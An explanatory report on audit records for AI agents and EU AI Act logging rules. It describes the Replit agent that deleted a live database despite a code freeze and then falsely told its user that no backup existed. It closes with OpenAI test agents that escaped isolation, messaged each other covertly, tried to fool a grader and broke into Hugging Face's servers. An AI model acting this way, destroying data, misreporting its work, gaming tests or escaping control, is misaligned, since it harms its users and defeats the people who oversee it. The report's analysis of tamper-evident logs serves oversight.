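In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The agent came from Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the project included a written instruction for the agent to change nothing without explicit permission. Lemkin later restored the data from a backup. He described the project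 as a demo app, but said he had lost about 100 hours of work.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the deletion to July 18, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called it "unacceptable". It is much harder to find out who or what authorised the command, and under which policy, than to confirm the deletion, which is undisputed.

Most of the public evidence about the command comes from the agent. In Lemkin's screenshots, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. Solozobov describes the same incident as a `DROP DATABASE` event. `DROP DATABASE` is meant to delete everything, whereas `db:push` is usually the name of a script that makes a database's structure match the code and can destroy data as a side effect. The agent's account is also weak evidence because it wrongly told Lemkin that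 no backup existed.

Even with a truthful account, an auditor would also need the instruction in force when the agent made the change and the permissions its session held. Lemkin's instruction forbade the change, but Replit's platform allowed it because the same database then served for both testing and live use. Two days after the deletion, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", NDTV reports, so Replit evidently did not have the full answer yet.

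If Replit had given an auditor a log of the session, the auditor would have had to check first that nobody had changed it since July 18, and then whether it contained enough information to answer the question.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the new record and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = H(record n, hash of entry n − 1).

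Suppose the online shop's agent pays three refunds, and the log uses a toy hash that anyone can check by hand. To hash each entry, the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in dollars and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses an agreed value of 100 instead.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | 7 × 100 + 25 = 725 | 725 |
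| 2 | $400 | 7 × 725 + 400 = 5,475 | 475 |
| 3 | $60 | 7 × 475 + 60 = 3,385 | 385 |

Someone at the shop now changes the second refund to $40 to hide the kettle mistake. An auditor who recalculates that entry gets 7 × 725 + 40 = 5,115, so its hash should be 115, but the log contains 475.

The culprit could replace 475 with 115. Entry 3 would then need the hash 865, because 7 × 115 + 60 = 865, but it still has 385. To hide the change, the culprit has to recalculate every later hash, which is easy for a computer even with millions of entries. The chain would then read 725, 115, 865 and pass every check, and only someone who had kept the old final hash, 385, could detect the change.

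Another weakness of the toy hash is that refunds of $1,400 and $400 give the same last three digits. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character hashes, and no known method can find a second record with the same hash.

### Signatures, outside deposits and custody

A digital signature makes it harder to rebuild the chain. The logging software signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, an intruder who can edit the log could calculate the hashes 115 and 865 but couldn't sign them. The shop's own staff may have the key, though, so a signature gives little protection against the organisation an auditor is investigating.

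The shop can address this by regularly depositing its latest hash with an outside body, a practice called anchoring. The outside body doesn't need to see any refunds. If the third hash was 385 when the shop deposited it at noon, but is 865 in the chain the shop later produces, the auditor knows someone has rewritten the chain.

The deposit should also state how many entries the chain had, because if the shop deleted entry 3, the first two would still form a valid chain. Anchoring doesn't protect entries made since the last deposit. With hourly deposits, the shop would have 55 minutes to rewrite the entry for a refund it paid at five past the hour.

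A hash can prove that a record changed but can't restore the original, so the auditor also benefits from a full copy of the log in storage that neither the agent nor the team running it can edit. Replit's Enterprise customers can now keep such a copy. Replit's *Audit Logs* describes records of "who did what, when, and where" in an organisation, available only to these customers. According to Replit (2026), all of them have been able to send the events to outside services such as Splunk or Microsoft Sentinel since March 2026. A customer who does so has a copy that Replit can't quietly change, although Replit's software still determines which events it contains.

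The table shows what each measure detects when the shop adds it to the ones before.

| What someone does | Hash chain | Plus signatures | Plus outside deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one entry and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Rebuilds the chain without the key | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Rebuilds the chain with the key | Missed | Missed | Detected back to the last deposit |
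| Deletes the newest entries | Missed | Missed | Detected back to the last deposit |
| Writes a false entry at the time | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Never logs the event | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The problems in the last two rows are the most serious for an auditor. If a fault in the payment tool makes it record $40 while paying out $400, the false entry still gets a valid hash, signature and deposit. If the agent pays a refund through a second tool that nobody connected to the log, the entry numbers show no gap, because the payment never got a number. To find either problem, the auditor has to compare the log with a record the shop's software did not write, such as the bank statement.

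### AIREP's four records

A protocol for agents' records has to define what an entry means as well as how to protect it. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental protocol. The first version, from August 2026, centred on a single decision record. The September revision has four kinds of record because a record of a decision to stop an agent, for example, doesn't show that the order arrived or that the agent stopped.

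Suppose an agent asks to add a column to a customer database, a person approves this, and the agent's tool then empties the table.

| Record | What it reports | Entry in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What a person or a rule decided | Release the request to add a column |
| Control | That someone sent or received the instruction | The database tool received it |
| Execution | That the tool ran, failed to run or suppressed an action | The tool ran a command |
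| Effect | The state that an observer found afterwards | The customer table is empty |

The Control record contains a hash of the authorised action, and the Execution record contains a hash of the action the tool ran. In this case the two hashes differ, so the auditor can see that the tool did something other than what the person approved. The auditor could miss this in an ordinary log that records only "request approved, command completed".

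An Effect record must also include whether the observer was the program that acted, an independent program, or unknown. An auditor would want to know this because an agent's own report can be false, as the Replit agent's statement about backups was.

AIREP uses all the integrity measures described above and sorts records into three levels. A record at the lowest level has the right structure and a correct hash. The next level requires a signature from a key that the auditor has accepted from another source, since anyone can put their own public key in a forged record. The highest level also requires an outside witness to sign the chain's latest hash, its length and the time. The auditor must have reason to believe that the witness is independent, because one company could hold both keys. Even an independent witness could dishonestly sign two conflicting versions of the chain and show them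 to different auditors. Abak recommends comparing several witnesses or using a public log to detect this.

All three levels concern where a record came from and whether it has changed, but none of them ensures that its content is true, as Abak states repeatedly.

A separate program compares the four kinds of record and reports "missing" when it can't find one. If a command ran and no Decision record exists, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the command or the approval wasn't recorded, as with the shop's refunds. To fix this, the company could set its database tool to block every destructive command that lacks a Decision record. If a destructive command still ran without one, that would be evidence that someone had bypassed the control or that it had failed.

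AIREP requires a Decision to name its basis, but not to include the exact version of the policy. An auditor could learn that a "freeze policy" applied on July 18 without being able to read what the policy said that day.

Hashes also raise a privacy problem because, as Abak warns, a hash is not encryption. If a record stores an approver's name only as a hash, and the company has 50 employees, anyone can hash all 50 names and see which one matches.

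The evidence that AIREP works is thin. Abak tried it on 11 invented scenarios based on the source code of Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, including a refused request, an approval that timed out and a mismatch between the action authorised and the one executed. One outside developer wrote software that produces records in an older version of the format. Another wrote a checker for the new version, and it gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. Nobody outside the project has yet shown that independently written software for producing and checking records works together on the same version. Abak also hasn't measured speed, storage or ease of use, so it is unclear whether keeping four signed records for every action would be practical on a busy platform.

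### Eight questions about one action

Even if Replit's log is genuine, the auditor still has to check whether it contains the answer to their question. Solozobov's Decision Evidence Maturity Model divides the evidence about an action into eight properties, each to be checked separately. The table applies them to the deletion of the database, using only the public reports.

| Property | The auditor's question | What the reports offer |
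|---|---|---|
| Actor identity | Who or what acted? | Replit's agent, in Lemkin's project |
| Principal authority | On whose behalf, and with whose approval? | Lemkin's; the agent wrote that it had no permission |
| Action boundary | What did the system request, allow, block and run? | Two different commands, and no list of permissions |
| Policy basis | Which rule or approval applied? | Lemkin's instruction, but not the platform's own rules |
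| Decision basis | What evidence or reasoning led to the action? | The agent's statement that the database looked empty |
| Data and resources touched | What did the action read or change? | Records on executives and companies |
| Lifecycle context | Which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use? | Apparently Claude 4 Sonnet, with no prompt or tool versions |
| Verification strength | Can someone check the evidence, or is it only a story? | Screenshots and public statements |

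This kind of table helps keep an auditor from mistaking a good answer to one question for an answer to the next. Solozobov argues that the container fallacy, or trusting a log because it exists, is persuasive because the missing fact is usually close to a recorded one. Suppose a tool firewall records that it permitted a command to a database. The entry proves that the command got through, but not what happened to the data, because the firewall doesn't monitor the database. A hurried reader may assume that the entry shows both. Similarly, a signed token that delegates authority to an agent shows what the agent was entitled to do, but not what it did.

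The model also rates an organisation's evidence on five levels:

1. Staff assemble evidence by hand after someone asks, which takes days or weeks.
2. The organisation has formal governance documents, but staff still reconstruct decisions by hand.
3. Software captures the properties as the system runs.
4. The organisation has tested its records against a set of questions.
5. It monitors continuously whether the records could still answer those questions.

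Each property gets its own rating, and the overall level is the lowest rating among the properties needed to answer the auditor's questions. A company at level 4 for actor identity and level 2 for policy basis would be at level 2 for the question Lemkin's case raises. This rule is better than the weighted averages in most trust scores for agents, because excellent records of who acted can't compensate for a missing policy.

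### What the Replit score hides

Solozobov's software also calculates a completeness score, which does use an average. It merges the first two properties, leaving seven, and gives each a weight of 1 if the evidence fills it, 0.5 if the evidence fills part of it and 0 if the evidence can't fill it. For Replit it found two full, two partial and two empty properties. The seventh, the agent's reasoning, counts as "opaque" and also gets 1. The score is therefore

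(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1) ÷ 7 = 57.1%.

The two empty properties are the policy basis and the limits on what the agent could do. Their absence supports the view that the main question remains unanswered in the public record, but the score is hard to interpret.

Solozobov gives opaque reasoning full marks because an auditor can use the "authorisation envelope" instead, which is the agent's inputs, permissions and possible outputs. In the Replit case, Solozobov finds that the public record doesn't include the agent's permissions. Scoring the reasoning as zero would reduce the total score to 42.9%.

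The software merges actor identity with principal authority. The combined property gets full marks because Replit's agent is known to have acted, although no public record shows what authority it had. The software also scores verification strength by whether the record contains the final action, so the deletion gets full marks there too, even though the evidence for it consists of screenshots and statements.

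Two other incidents got the same score and profile. One, reported on a user forum, involved Cursor, another coding tool. In the other, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a course platform's live system in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, blamed himself for letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish. The score doesn't reflect that Lemkin had forbidden changes while Grigorev had delegated them, a difference an auditor would regard as central.

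These ratings also cover only public evidence. Replit may have had internal logs that would have filled every gap, so the 57.1% figure is weak evidence of how well the company kept its records.

### What DEMM-Bench measured

Solozobov's DEMM-Bench, published in June 2026, contains 64 artificial cases that combine eight kinds of record with eight conditions. The record is complete in one condition. In the others, the software removes or corrupts part of it, such as the policy, the chain of delegated authority or the model version, or gives two fields conflicting information about who acted.

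A check overclaims if it passes a record that lacks something the auditor needs.

| What the check requires | Cases passed | Passed wrongly | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| The record fits a valid schema | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard kinds of document exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes a validator for its type | 8 | 0 | 0% |
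| Every required property is sufficient | 8 | 0 | 0% |

An auditor needs to check separately whether a record is intact and whether it is sufficient, because a perfectly preserved record may contain no information about the policy. In the ledger test, the presence alone of an entry, which can be a signed or hash-chained record, was a poor sign that the record was sufficient.

The 0% overclaim rate for Solozobov's own method, the property-level scorer in the last row, is less impressive than it looks, because a check that rejected every record would have the same rate. Only eight of the 64 cases had sufficient evidence. The scorer passed all eight, but so did the two simpler checks above it. In this test, a firm that only wanted a yes or no could have used the document checklist.

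The property-level scorer should be more useful for identifying what is missing, but here it was right in only 288 of 512 judgements (56.25%). It got all 64 right for the complete records but only half (224 of 448) for the damaged ones. It did worst on the action boundary, where it was right in a quarter of cases. An auditor could rely on this scorer to reject a damaged record from this set, but often not to identify the missing part.

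The 75% figure depends heavily on the choice of cases. The trace check passed damaged records in six of the seven damaged conditions, and each condition had eight cases. If half of the cases had been complete and the rest damaged in the same proportions, the check would have overclaimed on 43% of them. The scorer's accuracy was the same for all eight kinds of record, so the 64 cases provide much less evidence than 64 independent cases would.

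Solozobov designed the method, the cases and the answers, which could favour his own scorer. He reports perfect agreement between the benchmark's two sets of labels, but software generated both from the same rules, so the agreement shows only that the rules run consistently. He acknowledges that people might disagree with the labels, and he describes circular design as the most serious weakness of his earlier tests of the maturity model.

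The benchmark also can't show whether this scorer would help real companies. A stronger test would compare the scorer's answers on real incident records with those of several auditors who didn't help develop the method.

### Turning ordinary traces into audit evidence

*TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) argues that software can build audit evidence from ordinary OpenTelemetry traces by adding the missing information while the system runs. Companies would then not need a separate system for audit records, though Solozobov's argument could suggest that they do.

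In one example, Traccia traces an assistant that helps a lender approve loans. The developer registers the assistant as a high-risk system when it starts, and every later step in the trace inherits that label. One check blocks attempts to manipulate the model, and another removes personal details such as email addresses. The trace records which check acted and under which policy identifier. Traccia then adds the model's name, the session and hashes of the input and output. A compliance officer can review the trace, and Traccia records the officer's identity, decision and comments. Finally, it exports everything as an evidence package with its own hash.

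With this approach, an engineer who switches on tracing for another purpose also gets much of the audit record, and one trace identifier links the model's answer to the later review. This addresses Solozobov's complaint that companies spread the parts of a decision across unconnected logs. Tracing may also be more reliable than asking staff to fill in a form afterwards.

A trace can only include what the software can detect, so Traccia would not record a telephone approval unless someone entered it. In the loan example, the review also happens after the model has made its recommendation. For Lemkin's database, an officer's approval on July 19 would show that someone had looked at the deletion, but not that anyone had authorised it on July 18.

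Some of Traccia's settings suit debugging better than auditing. By default it limits a trace to ten levels of nested steps, to prevent a runaway program from using up memory, so the evidence may omit the deepest steps of a complicated run. Traccia also deletes raw traces after a period that depends on the customer's billing plan, but keeps the governance records separately. An auditor who arrives after the traces are deleted may find a reviewer's approval and a hash of the input, but no input to compare with the hash. The customer would have to choose a plan that keeps traces for as long as the law and its auditors require.

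Naik and colleagues call the resulting documentation "tamperproof", which is an overstatement. They don't describe signing the package or giving its hash to an outsider, so anyone who can edit the package can change a review from "rejected" to "approved" and calculate a new hash, as the culprit did in the three-refund example. The company could easily fix this by sending each package's hash to its auditor on the day of export.

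Traccia's developers appear to have written the paper, which reports no measured test. It compares Traccia with eight rival products only by listing features, so it can't show whether an auditor would answer more questions with Traccia's packages than with a rival's.

Solozobov doesn't object to traces as raw material, and his own software accepts them. A trace could pass his test if it included an approver, a policy version and a signed hash, which even an expensive ledger would need. A company that already has good traces should probably extend them, as long as it first lists the questions an auditor might ask and checks that something records each answer.

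### Testing the records before an incident

The five questions in *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, are a good starting list. A hash chain helps answer only the last one, whether the evidence is trustworthy.

According to Solozobov, the same work counted 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects and argued that many agents don't meet the basic requirements for an audit. The findings are security problems, so the count doesn't show how many of the six projects could answer all five questions.

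A company can test whether its records are good enough for an outside auditor without waiting for an incident. Replit, for example, could pick 20 past commands that changed live databases and give their records to someone outside the team. Without help from the engineers involved, that person would have to work out who approved each command, which policy applied, and what the database contained before and after. If they could name the approver in only 12 of the 20 cases, Replit would know that its approval records needed work.

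The auditor should draw the sample from the database's own list of changes, because a sample from the agent's log would miss every change that wasn't logged.

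## EU logging rules and the standards behind them

An outside auditor can examine only the logs that a company made and kept. The EU's AI Act will require companies to make and keep logs for systems it classes as high-risk, which include much of the AI used in recruitment, education, lending and law enforcement. The Act divides these duties between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

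Many systems fall outside these rules. The shop's refund agent and Replit's coding agent probably aren't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require logs of the kettle refund or the deleted database. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that even in the listed areas, not every system counts as high-risk. For instance, a program that only sorts job applications by date might fall under an exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

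### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act to postpone these duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

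Cooley, another law firm, says the first delay happened mainly because technical standards were late. Under the old timetable, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before the standards were finished.

According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant new date can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment program released in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2030 without the logging that the Act requires of one released a month later. Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the compliance deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

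Systems built into products may also end up with lighter duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes a new power for the European Commission to limit several of the Act's requirements, including those on logging, where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has to specify where this is the case by 2 August 2027.

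### Who has to log, keep, monitor and report

The Act spreads the work over several articles.

| Article | Who | Duty | Period or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
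| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation, following the instructions for use | While using it |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance, following a written plan | The system's lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | At most 15 days, and less for some incidents |

Article 12 requires only that a system be able to log. None of these articles explicitly requires the deployer to leave logging switched on. But deployers have to follow the instructions for use, so a provider can add that requirement there. Where relevant, the instructions must describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

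The words "under its control" create another gap. If a recruitment program runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably controls the logs, and if it runs on the employer's computers, the employer probably does. But the program may send each CV to a language model hosted by a third company, and then possibly neither of them controls the log of the model's inputs and outputs. The Act requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A sensible provider would use that agreement to get access to the model's logs.

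Logs must be kept for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, while providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. Three years after a disputed decision, an authority could therefore find documentation of how the system was supposed to work but no log of what it did. Banks and other financial institutions instead keep their logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

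Employers and providers both have to monitor the system. An employer sees only its own applicants, while a provider with 40 customers can combine their data and notice a fault that affects two or three people at each. The provider's monitoring under Article 72 therefore depends partly on deployers passing on what they find. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by February 2026. The amended Act requires it only to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

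A provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident is a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so Article 73 would not require a report of a death linked to a sepsis model that counted as a medical device.

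### Extra fields for remote biometric identification

The Act gives a minimum list of log contents for only one kind of system. Remote biometric identification compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The system's logs must be able to record:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
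- the people who verified the result.

Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

If a camera at a railway station compares 50,000 faces with a watchlist and reports three matches, the minimum log would contain the three matching faces but not the other 49,997. An auditor could check whether the three matches were right, but couldn't find a wanted person the system had missed. The benefit is that the station wouldn't have to store the faces of people the system didn't match.

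### What the Act leaves open

For every other high-risk system, Article 12 gives three purposes instead of a list. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and support the deployer's monitoring. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

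The level of detail in the logs must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". One provider might record every applicant's score and the model version that produced it, while another records only errors and daily totals. Both could argue that they comply, but only the first provider's logs could help an auditor check how the system scored a particular applicant.

The articles on logging also don't require any protection against alteration. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't mention logs, and an employee with permission to edit the logs isn't an outsider. An authority can demand the logs under a provider's control, but the Act doesn't require a hash chain, a signature or a deposit with a third party that would show whether someone had changed them beforehand.

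The Act can reasonably leave open which events to log, because the same articles apply to exam-marking software, border control and medical devices, and a single list would suit few of them. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, also states that nobody can fully know what is worth recording until a system is running. The Act's lack of protection against alteration is harder to justify, because a log that its owner can secretly rewrite is weak evidence for any of these systems.

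### Two standards for logging

Two standards in preparation would partly answer Sharif's complaint that agents' makers have no standard for logging.

ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers event logging in AI systems generally, regardless of local law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* sets out the draft's logging requirements, which closely follow the purposes in Article 12. The draft includes ISO/IEC 24970 in its requirements, so a provider that follows the draft will also need the international standard.

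Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, attributes this division to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid doing the same work twice. ISO writes the technical specification, and CEN adds what companies need to show that they comply with EU law. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

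Neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage. The European draft went out to CEN's national members for comment on 28 May, and CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If CEN keeps to that date, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that EN 18286 is the first published standard to support the AI Act. The standard covers quality management, meaning the policies and procedures a provider needs, and the European logging draft takes its basic definition of traceability from it.

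#### What can trigger a log entry

The table of contents of the 2025 international draft divides logging triggers into three groups. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, has the same headings.

| Source of the trigger | Examples from the contents list |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier input, a potential attack, a user's request and its outcome |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attack, unwanted bias, out-of-domain input, model drift |
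| Human oversight | No separate examples |

The middle group connects monitoring with record-keeping. If a drift alarm triggers a log entry as well as an on-screen message, an auditor can later establish that the hospital's system had detected the change by a certain date and ask what the staff did about it.

#### How the drafts fill the gaps

The international draft lets the provider choose which events to log, but the choice must reflect the risks. The provider also has to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. If a provider left out applicants' scores, an auditor could then challenge its stated reason instead of guessing at it.

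The European draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't occur. This could help with the shop's empty approval field. If a supervisor's approval is expected before a large refund and none arrives, the software can log that as an event, though it would still miss approvals given by telephone.

It also explains what traceability means under Article 12. The logs should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating as the version put on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could do this without showing why the system rejected a particular person, so it could still be of little use for an explanation under Article 86.

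The international draft addresses alteration by telling the organisation to identify its own requirements for integrity and confidentiality. Its general requirements don't prescribe hash chains or any other method. Even timestamps are only recommended, since the draft says event entries "should" have them, and standards reserve "shall" for requirements.

### One unfamiliar job application

Suppose a railway company in Lyon uses a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and rejects any that score below 50. The provider developed the program with the CVs of people who had trained in France and released it after 2 December 2027, so the Act's new duties apply.

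On Monday, 10 January 2028, a mechanic who trained in Romania applies. The program doesn't recognise her diploma and gives her 38 points. She would have got 64 with the equivalent French diploma.

The program also has a detector for out-of-domain inputs, which measures how far each application is from those the provider used in development. Hers is 4.1 units away, above the limit of 3. The Act doesn't explicitly require such a detector, but Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to detect and address anomalies, as appropriate.

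The detection triggers a log entry. The international draft describes five components that an entry can include.

| Component | What the entry could hold |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 10 January 2028, 14:07:32 |
| Source | Input detector, version 2.3 |
| Event code | Out-of-domain input |
| Data | Application number, distance of 4.1, score of 38, model version |
| Severity | Medium |

The instructions tell the company to review flagged applications every Friday. On 14 January a recruiter reviewing the application notices the mistake, overrides the rejection and invites the mechanic to an interview. The program also logs the override.

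The recruiter then looks through the earlier entries. In its first month, the program flagged applications from 30 people who had trained abroad and rejected 27 of them, but it rejected only 40% of other applicants. The company now has reason to think that using the program as instructed may put applicants' fundamental rights at risk. Under Article 26(5), it must stop using the program and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay.

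It is less clear whether this is also a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. One low score that a recruiter corrected within four days would probably not qualify. The 27 rejections might qualify if they amounted to unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of victims, so the company would need legal advice quickly.

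If the company identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting duties in Article 73 apply to the company itself.

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the program caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. It has at most 15 days, which the Act counts from when the provider learns of the incident or, "where applicable", from when the deployer does. That wording leaves some doubt about whose awareness starts the 15 days, so a careful provider would count from the recruiter's discovery and report by 29 January.

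The report would normally go to the national authority. If the provider had built the program on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI or Google might, the report would go to the Commission's AI Office instead.

The provider must also investigate. To preserve some of the evidence, the Act bars it from altering the program in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. If the provider retrained the model on foreign diplomas that weekend and deleted the old version, nobody could test why the mechanic had scored 38.

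This process began with one log entry. Without the detector, the score of 38 would have looked like any other low score, and the recruiter would have had no reason to open the file.

### Keeping logs while limiting personal data

The mechanic was lucky that someone noticed within a week. Suppose nobody had, and she complained in September after hearing that other Romanian applicants had also failed. By then the company could have deleted the log entry, because the six-month minimum retention period ended on 10 July.

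One argument for longer retention is that some harm becomes visible only across many records. Suppose the fault were subtler, and each month the program rejected three of the five applicants who trained abroad, compared with 40% of everyone else. A company that deleted its logs every month might never find the fault, because it would only ever see three rejections out of five, and chance alone would produce at least that many 32% of the time. Six months of logs would show 18 rejections out of 30, and chance would produce at least that many about 2% of the time. Two years of logs would show 72 out of 120, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

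Deletion can also remove evidence against the company, and the company itself decides how long to keep the log beyond the required minimum.

The arguments for keeping less are strong too. A CV can contain a photograph, an address, a gap caused by illness, or membership of a trade union. Few people in the log will ever complain, but keeping it exposes everyone in it to data theft and to unexpected uses of their data, such as training the next version of the program. A record of who reviewed each application and how long they took is useful evidence of human oversight, but a manager could also use it to monitor how fast recruiters work.

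The AI Act doesn't settle the conflict between log retention and data protection. It leaves the GDPR in force, and the GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as they need it. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require keeping logs for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. A company can therefore cite the Act as a reason to keep some logs, but not as permission to keep unlimited personal data. Data protection law may sometimes require it to delete logs before the six months are up.

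The draft standards also differ on how long to keep logs. The European draft requires a provider to consider whether any harm it has identified is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. A lost job might count as irreversible, and discrimination can take years to discover, so this rule could require keeping logs for much longer than six months. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, the international draft would have organisations store long-term only the logs they need for regulatory or legal purposes. An outside party would get access only with permission and if it could guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion.

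A company can reduce the conflict by splitting the record. The railway company could keep names and CVs in a separate file and delete them once the time for complaints has passed. It could keep a second file for longer, with the score, the model version, the detector's reading and whether the applicant had trained in France. Those fields would be enough to find the 27 rejections out of 30.

However, a record without a name can't help the mechanic if she complains after the company has deleted her file. It may not be anonymous either. If the log gave the country of training and only one Romanian mechanic applied in January, her colleagues could work out whose score was 38. The international draft requires providers to explain and justify any limits they put on logging for privacy reasons. That should make it harder for a company to use privacy as an excuse for not keeping a log that is merely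 inconvenient.

Some checks for bias need more sensitive data. Training abroad is only a rough guide to someone's ethnic origin, so the company might need to know applicants' ethnicity to test for discrimination properly. According to Lewis Silkin, the amended Act allows providers and deployers of any AI system to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

### Trust scores

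Neither logging standard's table of contents has a heading for trust scores. The AI Act requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but that figure describes the system as a whole, not a single prediction or an agent's record. Hood's format for sharing agents' scores is only a draft.

A company could still log changes in a score. The European draft counts any change of state as an event, so the fall in the refund agent's score from 0.91 to 0.84 would qualify if the shop applied the draft voluntarily. An auditor could then see when the shop cut the agent's limit to $50 and which refund caused the cut.

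## What alarms and records showed in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had alarms, staff on call and detailed transcripts, so the incident shows how well each worked. The incident is only indirect evidence about customers' systems, because these were internal tests and OpenAI had switched off some of its production safeguards. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

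The missing safeguards probably made a large difference. OpenAI's August 26 technical report describes a later experiment in which agents ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. In this setup, they could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. Auto-review, the feature that checks a coding agent's riskier actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and describes some of the results as preliminary.

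### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

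The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Many agents had already worked out the secret codes that counted as answers. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's grader did not check for this, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

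### From the first signals to the public statement

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | No response described |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response described |
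| June 27 | A security tool flags unusual network scanning | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' traffic crashes the package server, and a second alert follows | Responders find that someone has gained administrator access, take the server offline and rebuild it |
| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | No response described |
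| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | No response described |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual activity involving the package server's credentials | Responders begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
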